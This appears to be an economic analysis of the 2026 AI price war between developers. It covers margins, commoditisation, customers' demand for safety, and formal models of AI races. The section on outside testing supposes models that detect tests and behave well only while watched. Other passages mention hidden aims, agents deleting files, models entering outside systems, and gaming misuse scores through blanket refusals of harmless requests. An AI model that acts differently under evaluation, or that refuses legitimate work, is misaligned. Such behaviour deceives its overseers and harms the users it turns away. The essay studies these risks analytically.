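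OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were passing on savings from more efficient models. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the two were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit. Both explanations can be true, because efficiency makes a price cut affordable, but a developer without rivals could keep more of the savings. Anthropic's retreat on Sonnet 5 pricing is probably the clearest sign of competition, since the company had evidently thought it could charge more.

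### What the accounts show

Results for the third quarter, from July to September, cover most of the price war.

| Developer | Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Second | $6.7 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI | Third | $10.0 billion | −109% |
| Anthropic | Second | $11.6 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic | Third | $17.0 billion | 15% |

The OpenAI figures come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which draws on investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but its revenue grew faster. The adjusted loss excludes share-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Including that pay lowers the margin to −135%.

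Price competition is not the main reason for these losses. OpenAI was already losing heavily before the summer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 operating loss as $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, a margin of −160%. OpenAI's margin improved while it was cutting prices, and Dina cites a Bloomberg report that the cuts helped revenue grow.

Anthropic's margin did shrink, though mostly for reasons other than competition. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as attributing the change to $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The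 adjusted margin excludes the donations but not the computing power.

Price cuts had a smaller effect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports Anthropic's estimate that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding this back, with usage and costs unchanged, would raise the adjusted margin from 15% to about 18%. This probably overstates the effect of the price cuts, because some customers would have used less at the old prices. Spending on computing power rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, and would still have reached 56% with the $600 million added back.

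These accounts reflect little of the effect of September's price cuts, since Opus 5.5 came out only nine days before the quarter ended. The two companies' margins are also not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales.

Competition can also hold a developer's margin down while that margin is rising. If serving costs fall by half and rivals force the developer to pass most of the saving on to customers, its margin may improve but still be lower than it would have been without those rivals. OpenAI's better result in the third quarter therefore does not refute premise 3.

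### How much each customer is worth

The incentive channel depends on gross margin, which neither company's operating results reveal. Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin vary widely because analysts disagree about which costs to count. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data company, inferred about 44% for the second quarter from data on computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 60% overall and more than 80% on selling model access directly, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*. Dina (2026) notes in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* that a reported margin of 80% excludes training costs. This exclusion is correct for the incentive channel because training is a fixed cost.

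According to Anthropic's accounts, all its computing power in the third quarter, including what it used for research and training, cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue. Its gross margin was therefore probably above 42%, unless it had large serving costs besides computing. It still earns a substantial profit on an additional customer, so it has a financial reason to improve whatever customers notice.

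OpenAI's gross margin seems to be lower. The Information reported in early 2026 that it had fallen from about 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, before the price war began.

Low prices don't necessarily mean thin gross margins at Chinese developers either. In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day in which it spent $87,072 on chips. Charging the full price of its R1 model for every token would have brought in $562,027, for a gross margin of about 85%. Its actual revenue was much lower, because it gave away a lot of usage and charged less for another model. When Zhipu was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, it disclosed a gross margin of 50% for the first half of 2025, down from 56% in 2024. It also lost about twelve times its revenue in those six months. All these figures predate the price war.

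### Are models becoming commodities?

Prices will probably keep falling towards cost if customers come to see models as interchangeable. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, makes this more likely. The developer gains much of the stronger model's skill without repeating the research, so it has less spending to recoup and can charge less. Anthropic has accused Alibaba, which makes the competing Qwen models, of illicitly accessing its models.

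Open weights add to the pressure because any company with suitable chips can sell access to the same model, and competition among these hosts keeps the price close to the cost of serving it. Customers can also build on an open model, as the company behind the coding tool Cursor did when it based its Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 instead of relying entirely on Claude. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst explains that Nvidia can also offer powerful open models at low cost because its main aim is to sell more chips.

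Switching is also often easy. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which sells contract review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. At the end of September, Anthropic had only $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Most of its customers could therefore leave fairly soon.

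Yet customers pay extra for better models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August were Chinese. But Liu reports that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task. OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most, because it attracts people who want to choose among models. A large company that has connected a model to its files, security checks and internal software has more to redo when it switches.

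Anthropic's customers also spend more over time. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, so customers who together spent $1 million a year ago now spend about $9 million. Customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the past year provide 74% of its revenue. SemiAnalysis concluded from such figures that Anthropic had pricing power, but its forecast that Anthropic would make a profit above $1 billion in the third quarter proved wrong. High retention during a boom in AI agents mainly reflects customers finding more uses for the models, so it does not show that they would stay if a rival offered the same quality for half the price.

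Products built on a model may retain customers better than the model itself does. PitchBook argues that switching costs outlast leads on benchmarks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, customers can store reusable instructions and connections to their own data. But OpenAI sells a close substitute, Codex, and the Spellbook case suggests that a developer that moves into applications can drive away companies that used to buy its model.

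Scarce computing power also keeps prices from falling. A developer that is short of chips gains little by undercutting rivals, because it could not serve the customers it attracted. But the same scarcity forced Anthropic to pay more for computing power, so much of the benefit went to the owners of data centres.

On balance, the evidence suggests that any given level of capability becomes a commodity within months, although the most capable models at any given time are not commodities. *Up the Stack* suggested that AI companies might escape thin margins by making their products as hard to switch away from as business software. They have not yet done so, and still depend heavily on having a better model than their rivals.

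### Investors as a cushion

Thin or negative margins need not reduce spending while investors cover the difference. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, excluding pay in shares. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Selling 1% of the company at that valuation would raise $12.5 billion, more than its adjusted operating loss for the quarter. Its budget therefore depends more on what investors expect it to earn later than on what it earns now.

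Anthropic has larger reserves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus for its public share sale that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its stock-market listing in November then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

A rich parent company can play the same role. Google can fund its models from the rest of its business, and its parent, Alphabet, sold $84.75 billion of shares in 2026. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June. A developer with a rich parent can charge low prices for years, but it also depends on the parent's other priorities.

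Investors' money makes developers less likely to cut safety budgets when margins shrink, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to put competition ahead of safety. High valuations may also make developers more cautious by giving them more to lose, as valuable charters did for the banks Keeley studied.

Commitments to buy computing power make the financial cushion smaller than it looks. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year of September 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, by the numbers*, found that 70% by value of $630 billion in contracts was non-cancellable. If revenue fell short, Anthropic would have to cut other spending, such as on staff. It might also have spare computing power, which would lower the cost of safety experiments, but managers could use it to train a stronger model instead.

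### A listing and a funding drought

A stock market listing makes it easier for a developer to raise money and exposes it to shareholders who want profits. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that, in the near term, Anthropic will prioritize Claude Code's cost efficiency over improving its abilities. Quarterly accounts also make any squeeze on margins public, which could increase the pressure to cut spending that brings in no revenue.

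Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to demand such cuts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. An independent trust can elect most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These rules protect managers who want to spend on safety, but don't require managers to do so. The share price still matters to managers, because a low price would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep staff paid partly in shares.

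OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, so it still depends on private investors. In October, OpenAI reported annualized revenue $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Discrepancies like this could make investors more hesitant.

If AI developers could no longer raise money, OpenAI would be in trouble sooner than Anthropic. OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter were about $20.9 billion, and it would have had to cut them by just over half to break even at the same revenue. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash during the first nine months of 2026, and its reserves could cover several quarters of its computing commitments even if revenue fell. The budget channel would therefore matter most for OpenAI and for smaller developers without a wealthy parent company.

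### The verdict by market

Premise 3 is most convincing for routine work that many models can do, such as summarizing documents, answering common customer questions and writing simple code. OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna and the popularity of Chinese models suggest that buyers respond strongly to price for such work. An efficient developer may still earn a good gross margin, but it cannot charge much more than the price of the cheapest adequate model.

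Prices are also falling for the most capable models that businesses buy, but margins have held up better. Anthropic charges two and a half times as much for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5.5 and made an adjusted profit during the price war. Its advantage lasts only until rivals catch up, so developers have a reason to race to protect their margins.

Consumer subscriptions show less sign of a price war. Claude Pro still costs $20 a month, and developers compete largely through better models and higher usage limits. Free users put more strain on margins. OpenAI began showing them ads in February, and in August it said the ads were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, which is small compared with its losses.

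Most developers sell in more than one of these markets, and profits from one can pay for safety work in another. By the end of September, the high cost of computing power had squeezed Anthropic's overall margins more than price competition had. Results for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first to reflect September's lower prices for a full quarter.

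## Which kinds of AI safety customers will pay for

A developer in a price war has little reason to cut safety work that attracts customers. Whether customers reward safety work depends on whom it protects and whether they can see its effects, but under Premise 4, they don't reward it.

### Six kinds of safety work

The table gives rough judgments of the quality elasticity of six kinds of safety work. A negative elasticity means a developer loses sales by doing more of that work.

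| Safety work | Who is hurt without it | What the buyer can see | Likely quality elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The customer | Failures in daily use | High |
| Resistance to hijacked instructions | The customer and people whose data it holds | Little until an attack succeeds | Moderate for companies, low for consumers |
| Protection of minors | Young users | Age checks and restrictions | Positive for parents and schools, negative for many other users |
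| Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | Mostly outsiders | Refusals of harmless requests | Zero or negative |
| Research on models' hidden aims | Outsiders, and sometimes the customer | Almost nothing | Near zero |
| Delay before release for testing | Customers and outsiders | A rival's newer model | Negative |

Customers soon notice when a coding agent deletes files or a chatbot invents a legal citation. In Shapiro's model of reputation, a small price premium is enough to maintain quality that customers can judge quickly, so this kind of safety should survive fairly thin margins. Resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or email that the AI system reads, is harder to judge. A customer who has had no trouble can't tell whether the model is resistant or nobody has attacked it.

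A filter against biological misuse gives most customers no benefit they can notice, and it annoys biologists whose legitimate questions it blocks. Research on detecting goals that a model secretly pursues could protect customers from sabotage, but they cannot check whether it worked.

When the elasticity is negative, safety measures drive customers away, and lower margins reduce the profit lost with each one. Suppose a stricter filter drives away 100 customers. If each brought in $60 of gross profit, the filter costs the developer $6,000. If a price war has cut the profit per customer to $40, the filter costs only $4,000. But competition also gives annoyed customers more alternatives, and if 200 leave instead of 100, the cost rises to $8,000.

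### What companies look for

Large companies rank some kinds of safety near the top when choosing an AI platform. Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American business decision makers in July for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Among those at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called accuracy very important, 75% said the same of security, privacy and data handling, and 73% of legal and compliance requirements. Total cost came eighth of 12 factors, at 52%.

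Answers about past decisions were similar. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the previous year, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, and only 22% gave lower cost.

These results count against premise 4 for safety that protects buyers, though they don't measure how much demand responds to safety. A company may consider security very important but think every leading developer is secure enough, so better security would win no sales. The accuracy and data security that companies ask about mainly protect the companies themselves. Companies consider outsiders' interests mainly to comply with the law, so how much those interests affect a purchase depends on what the law requires.

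Customers can also protect themselves instead of paying for a safer model. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on companies that use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The share that let agents change live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. One month's change in a survey may be partly chance, but it suggests that some companies responded to doubts about agents by adding human review. Such review protects their own systems but does little for the victims of someone else's misuse.

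### What consumers will pay for

Consumers value privacy but often don't know what they are getting. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions with randomly varied prices and features. On average, their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep developers from training models on them.

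People may be less willing to pay when the money is their own. More than 80% said they were concerned about how developers used their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on them, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. They didn't choose their assistant based on trust either. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but only 7% of all users had Claude as their main assistant, while 58% had ChatGPT.

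Human review is also one way developers detect misuse, so the privacy feature that users valued most could make outsiders less safe.

A credible guarantee can increase what people will pay. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label that ruled out any leak of their data, and the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum. Real labels can rarely offer such certainty, and no developer could honestly guarantee that its AI can't be hijacked or has no hidden aims.

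Some users prefer a product with fewer safeguards. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT over mental health concerns. He said this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" and that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases. He also said that new tools made it safe to do so, so the decision doesn't prove that OpenAI put sales first. But it shows that the company saw a drawback in annoying the majority to protect a minority.

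Customers don't want unlimited flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants used a model that researchers had made more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Participants rated how useful and enjoyable their conversations were, and the ratings are consistent with companies already providing about as much sycophancy as users like. That level may still be too high for a user who is losing touch with reality.

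### How competing clients pay for a safer model

Many people encounter AI through a company that has built a product on a developer's model. Tsoy models this arrangement with one provider, which develops the model, and several client firms that sell competing products. The travel agencies with chatbots are the running example. Events happen in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
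2. Each client separately bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Accidents cost the clients money through fines or lost reputation. The provider bears none of these costs directly. A client's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is:

unit cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

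Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b sets the size of the avoidable accident costs. The client adds k examples of safety training data, and the provider supplies n. The provider's data is less relevant to the client's business, so ρ is below 1. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the client's own. The last parameter, β, sets how quickly accidents fall as training data grows. If β is 1, doubling the total halves the avoidable cost.

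A client adds data until another example costs as much as it saves. If each example costs λ, and A is the profit the client loses when its unit cost rises by one, it aims for a total of:

k + n^ρ = (βbA / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

If the provider has already supplied that much, the client adds nothing.

Competition makes clients invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's combined profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take bookings from other agencies. Those bookings are a gain for the agency, but for the industry they are mostly a transfer between firms.

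But more rivals can also reduce how much each client invests. The figures below follow from Tsoy's formulas when β is 1, the clients' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and the provider does little safety training itself. They are scaled so that 100 is the level each client would choose if only two were competing.

| Number of clients | Safety level each client chooses | Level that maximizes joint profit |
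|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

With ten clients, each chooses twice the level that would maximize the industry's profits, but a third less than it would choose with only one competitor. In a more crowded market, each client sells and earns less, so the same training data protects fewer sales. This is the incentive channel, because no client in the model has trouble borrowing, although Tsoy describes the lower profits as limiting firms' ability to invest.

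Making the clients' products more alike has a similar effect at first. But once the products are close substitutes, making them even more alike raises investment, because a small cost advantage then wins many customers.

The provider may also invest too little because it captures only part of what safety saves its clients. Suppose $1 million of extra safety training would save each of five clients $300,000, or $1.5 million in total. If the provider can capture half of the savings through higher fees, it earns $750,000, which is less than the training cost. The clients would gain by jointly paying for the training, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided whether to invest. The problem is worse when the provider charges by the token, as most developers do, because these fees discourage use and leave less profit to share.

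A provider with more clients has a stronger incentive to invest, because one round of training benefits all of them. With enough clients, the provider invests so much that the clients add nothing themselves, and total investment rises with the number of clients.

All this concerns competition among a developer's customers, whereas the price war is between developers. Tsoy's main model has a single provider, but an appendix sketches a market with several. In that sketch, competition lowers access fees without changing safety investment, because each provider still captures the same share of any additional savings. This would count against premise 1. However, the sketch assumes that clients are matched with providers before anyone invests in safety, and that there is some obstacle to switching. Without that obstacle, price competition removes all the providers' profit from serving clients and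 drives them out of the market. Switching between AI models is often easy, so the sketch may understate the harm from a price war.

The model also leaves out catastrophic risk. It assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as training data increases, as errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice tend to do, but there is no record of catastrophes from which to estimate such a curve. A catastrophe could also do far more damage than any client would pay for, so clients' costs would be a poor guide to how much prevention is worth. The model also excludes safeguards with a negative elasticity, because it assumes that more safety training never makes a product less useful.

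### Do customers leave after an incident

There is little evidence on how safety incidents affect AI developers' sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the quarter in which it disclosed that its models had entered outside systems, but demand was growing so fast that the increase could hide a substantial loss of customers.

The clearest measured customer reaction followed a dispute over values. In February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, though Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreed to similar limits with OpenAI.

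*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) found that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. But ChatGPT's daily US users were soon down only 2% from the previous week. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on one day and 25% on the next.

The episode shows that some customers will act on behalf of outsiders when the issue is simple, widely known and tied to a particular company. It also suggests that, relative to its size, a small developer has more to gain from a good reputation than a large one has to lose. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times Claude's, so if 1% of it had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. The figures cover only a few days, so they don't show whether the new customers stayed.

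Most incidents are harder for customers to learn about. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that US-listed companies disclose to investors. Of the 1,901 incidents it could match with filings from before and after the event, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

The filings also suggest which harms companies expect to pay for. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the flow of reliable news. Companies are legally required to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so this gap is roughly what one would expect if harm to outsiders seldom reduces profits. However, few of the 328 companies are frontier developers, and risk disclosures are often generic.

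### Why outside tests tell buyers little

Independent tests could help customers compare aspects of safety they can't see for themselves, but testers depend on developers for access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organization METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a new model. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Harder tests also cost more. One company that wanted to test whether models could exploit unknown software flaws would have had to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

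Even unlimited testing time would not solve the problem of models that recognize tests. Suppose one model takes a dangerous shortcut in 5% of real tasks and another in 0.1%, but both detect the tests and behave perfectly during them. Both get a perfect score, so customers have no reason to pay more for the safer one. The more dangerous model might even score higher if it is better at spotting tests. A developer can reduce this problem by hiding the signs of testing, but customers can't easily verify that it has succeeded.

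The problem is smaller for reliability than for hidden aims. Customers can check reliability test results against their own experience, but test results may be their only evidence about an AI's hidden aims.

### New York's scores for heart surgeons

Hospitals show what can happen when a published score affects a seller's business. In 1990, New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill their patients were, and later added rates for individual surgeons. Edward Hannan and colleagues found that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.2% in 1989 to 2.5% in 1992. But deaths also fell substantially in Massachusetts, which published no such scores.

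Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating better or by avoiding high-risk patients. Suppose 90 patients each have a 2% risk of dying and ten have a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 3.8% if the surgeon operates on all of them, and 2% if the surgeon turns away the ten sickest. Adjusting the rate for how ill the patients were should remove this advantage, but surgeons can see signs of danger that aren't in the official records.

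In a 2003 study, David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published scores, with patients in other states. After publication, surgeons in the two states performed bypass surgery on healthier patients than before, relative to surgeons elsewhere, and results for sicker heart patients got worse. Other researchers dispute that New York's surgeons avoided sick patients. Eric Peterson and colleagues found that the share of elderly New Yorkers who left the state for bypass surgery did not increase, and that death rates among elderly New Yorkers who had the surgery fell faster than the national average.

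Hospitals could also improve their adjusted scores without improving care, by recording more of their patients' illnesses. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from about 7% in 1989 to 17% in 1991. Some of the increase was probably due to more careful record-keeping, but it still gave hospitals better scores for the same number of deaths.

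An AI developer could similarly raise a misuse score by making its model refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request, which would turn away the security staff and biologists who most need help. It could also train the model on material resembling the test. New York at least counted real deaths, whereas most AI safety scores measure behaviour in artificial situations. A score that counted both dangerous answers and wrongful refusals would be harder to game, as would one based on incidents in real use.

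### Whether informed buyers make competition safe

*The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, Civitas Institute, 2026) argues that competition can make AI safer. If two developers offer similarly capable models, companies will prefer the one that is demonstrably safer, and developers will respond to that demand. For example, Frazier suggests that executives may hesitate to adopt xAI's Grok because of its risk profile. Monopolies can neglect quality, as Western Union did with its telegraph network in the 19th century, because their customers have nowhere else to go.

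The argument holds only if customers understand the risks of each model and have a real choice between models that differ in safety, ability and price.

Business customers largely have that choice. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies and found that 81% were using or testing at least three model families. The survey comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, but Morning Consult found that only 27% of the largest companies relied on a single main platform. Consumers also have plenty of assistants to choose from, though most still mainly use ChatGPT.

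Customers meet the condition about knowledge for reliability and partly for data security. Frazier expects research and new disclosure laws to improve their knowledge, and expects insurers and company boards to scrutinize models before purchase. Insurers and boards need reliable evidence to do this, and short tests don't provide it when models may recognize that they are being tested.

The customer must also care about the harm. Suppose a company knows that a cheaper model is more likely to help strangers build a biological weapon. Its own purchase barely changes that risk, and the company keeps all of the savings. Some companies would still pay more for a safer model out of conscience or fear of bad publicity, but a price war makes this more expensive by widening the price gap between the cheapest model and the safest. Frazier's comparison assumes that the two models are otherwise equal.

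Frazier accepts that having more frontier developers may make loss of control or model theft more likely, but considers that risk better than the stagnation that concentration would bring. Customers can't settle which danger is worse through their purchases, because a company that buys from the most careful developer is still exposed to harm from the least careful one.

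## Racing to be first, and how it differs from a price squeeze

A developer that already earns plenty may neglect safety in the hope of earning far more. A price squeeze leaves profits too low to reward or pay for safety, whereas in a race the expected profits from being first are so high that any delay for safety looks expensive. If racing is the main reason for weak safety, wider margins might not help, and the problem would remain even if premise 3 were false.

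### Two pairs of developers

Take two developers with gross margins of 80% and more cash than they need. Both believe that the first to build an AI capable of doing most research by itself will dominate the market, and that this position is worth $1 trillion. One of them considers testing a new model for three more months, which would cost $50 million. If each month of delay lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point, the delay costs:

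3 × 1% × $1 trillion = $30 billion

The developer could easily pay for the test, but skips it because of the delay.

Now suppose two developers sell nearly identical models at a gross margin of 5%. Each copies the other's advances within weeks, so neither expects to gain from being first. The test again costs $50 million. If the new model would add $100 million in monthly revenue, a three-month delay costs only $15 million in gross profit. These developers can afford the delay but may struggle to pay for the test.

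A race therefore mainly threatens safety work that takes time, while a price squeeze mainly threatens work that takes money. The same change in margins can help one kind of work and hurt the other. If the second pair's margin rose to 80%, they could pay for the test more easily, but the delay would cost them $240 million.

The remedies differ too. A grant for testing would help the second pair, but the first pair doesn't need the money and might spend it on more chips. The first pair would slow down if the prize were smaller or if a rule delayed both equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines one way to shrink the prize: developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. They then lose less by not finishing first, so they develop AI more safely. The promise would do nothing for developers with 5% margins, because they have no such profits to donate.

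Developers can face both pressures at once. Investors are covering OpenAI's losses in the hope of much larger profits later, and that hope can ease the cash shortage that a price war creates. The timing of safety cuts may help distinguish the two pressures. A race should lead developers to shorten their tests when a rival is about to release a model, whereas a price squeeze should lead to cuts after prices fall, regardless of rivals' release plans.

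Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Four models published in 2026 build on that paper.

### More rivals and more resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk that AGI ends in disaster but delays its arrival.

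If the industry's total resources stay the same, dividing them among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

A simple example shows the logic. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 100, and otherwise earns the winner 80. The expected value of building it is:

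0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 100 = −28

A firm without rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 60. If the firm joins the race, has an even chance of winning, and doesn't change the risk by joining, it expects to lose only 44. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using methods for valuing the option to delay an investment. It also finds that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment.

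Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also see a case for a public AI project that puts safety first, since it could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

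If higher margins give developers more resources, they would improve safety only in a market with few firms. In a crowded market, a price war that left every developer with less money could even reduce the risk. However, the model takes each firm's resources as given, so it can't show how price competition would change them.

### Releasing too early or letting a rival go first

In Choi and colleagues' model, two developers have each built an AI that may be dangerous. Each can release it now or test it for one period first. A test may miss a danger, but a release always reveals it, and the developer can then withdraw the product. If a developer releases first and its product turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows.

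Suppose a safe product would earn $10 billion per period for a developer that had the market to itself. There is a 10% chance that the product is dangerous, in which case the developer must pay $100 billion. The expected first-period profit from releasing it untested is:

0.9 × $10 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion = −$1 billion

If the test is certain to find any danger, both developers would do better to wait. But suppose the first to release keeps 75% of the market instead of 50%, and the two products are so similar that they are either both safe or both dangerous. The advantage of going first is then worth:

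0.9 × 25% × $10 billion = $2.25 billion

This is more than the expected loss, so both release early. Neither gets ahead, so each ends up $0.5 billion worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

If the advantage of going first were worth between $0.5 billion and $1 billion, each developer would release early only if it expected the other to do so. A developer that shares the market also bears only half the expected loss, so releasing early costs it less. Two developers could therefore both release early because each fears the other will, even though both would prefer to wait.

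When tests are unreliable and the products are similar, each developer may instead prefer to let the other release first and see whether anything goes wrong. Together they could earn more if both released at once and learned from the results. But if a disaster would do enormous damage and the future matters about as much as the present, society is better off when neither releases early, so this delay is not a safety problem.

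Liability can align the developers' joint interests with society's. A developer should not necessarily pay for all the damage, because it doesn't receive all the benefit. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the developer receives a quarter of the total benefit, so making it pay a quarter of the damage gives it the right incentive. Competition can still make developers rush, so Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the advantage of going first, for instance by supporting open-weight models, and encouraging developers to use less similar technology. If these measures aren't enough, they see a case for direct regulation.

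Higher profits can make developers less careful in this model. If profits from a safe product halved to $5 billion while the penalty stayed at $100 billion, a developer that released early would expect to lose $5.5 billion in the first period. The advantage of going first would be worth only about $1.1 billion, so both developers would wait.

Choi and colleagues' main model leaves out price competition, but an appendix adds competition that reduces the profit per customer. Lower profits give each developer less reason to release early, but they weaken the developers' joint interest in an early release even more. A race to the bottom, in which developers would agree to wait if they could but rush because they compete, can therefore occur under a wider range of conditions. The model takes the danger of each product as given and leaves out spending to reduce it, so it can't show whether developers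 with lower profits would cut their safety budgets.

### When two developers can restrain each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without government intervention. The developers can change speed at any time in response to each other, unlike the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which choose only once. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a developer's top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the most capable AI gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster would end both developers' profits.

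Suppose development at top speed raises a developer's own profit by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 30%, while safety advances at half that speed. If both developers race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 5%. A developer that slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing gives up 20 percentage points of growth.

If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, these numbers divide it into three regions:

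| Risk of disaster per year | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | The developers race, and permanent restraint is not stable |
| 5% to 20% | Both racing and restraint are stable |
| Above 20% | Restraint is stable, and constant racing is not |

When the risk is below 5%, the extra growth from racing outweighs it even if both developers race. When the risk is above 20%, a leading developer gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Between these limits, both would prefer restraint, but each races if it expects the other to race. In this range, the threat of a future race can deter both from racing now.

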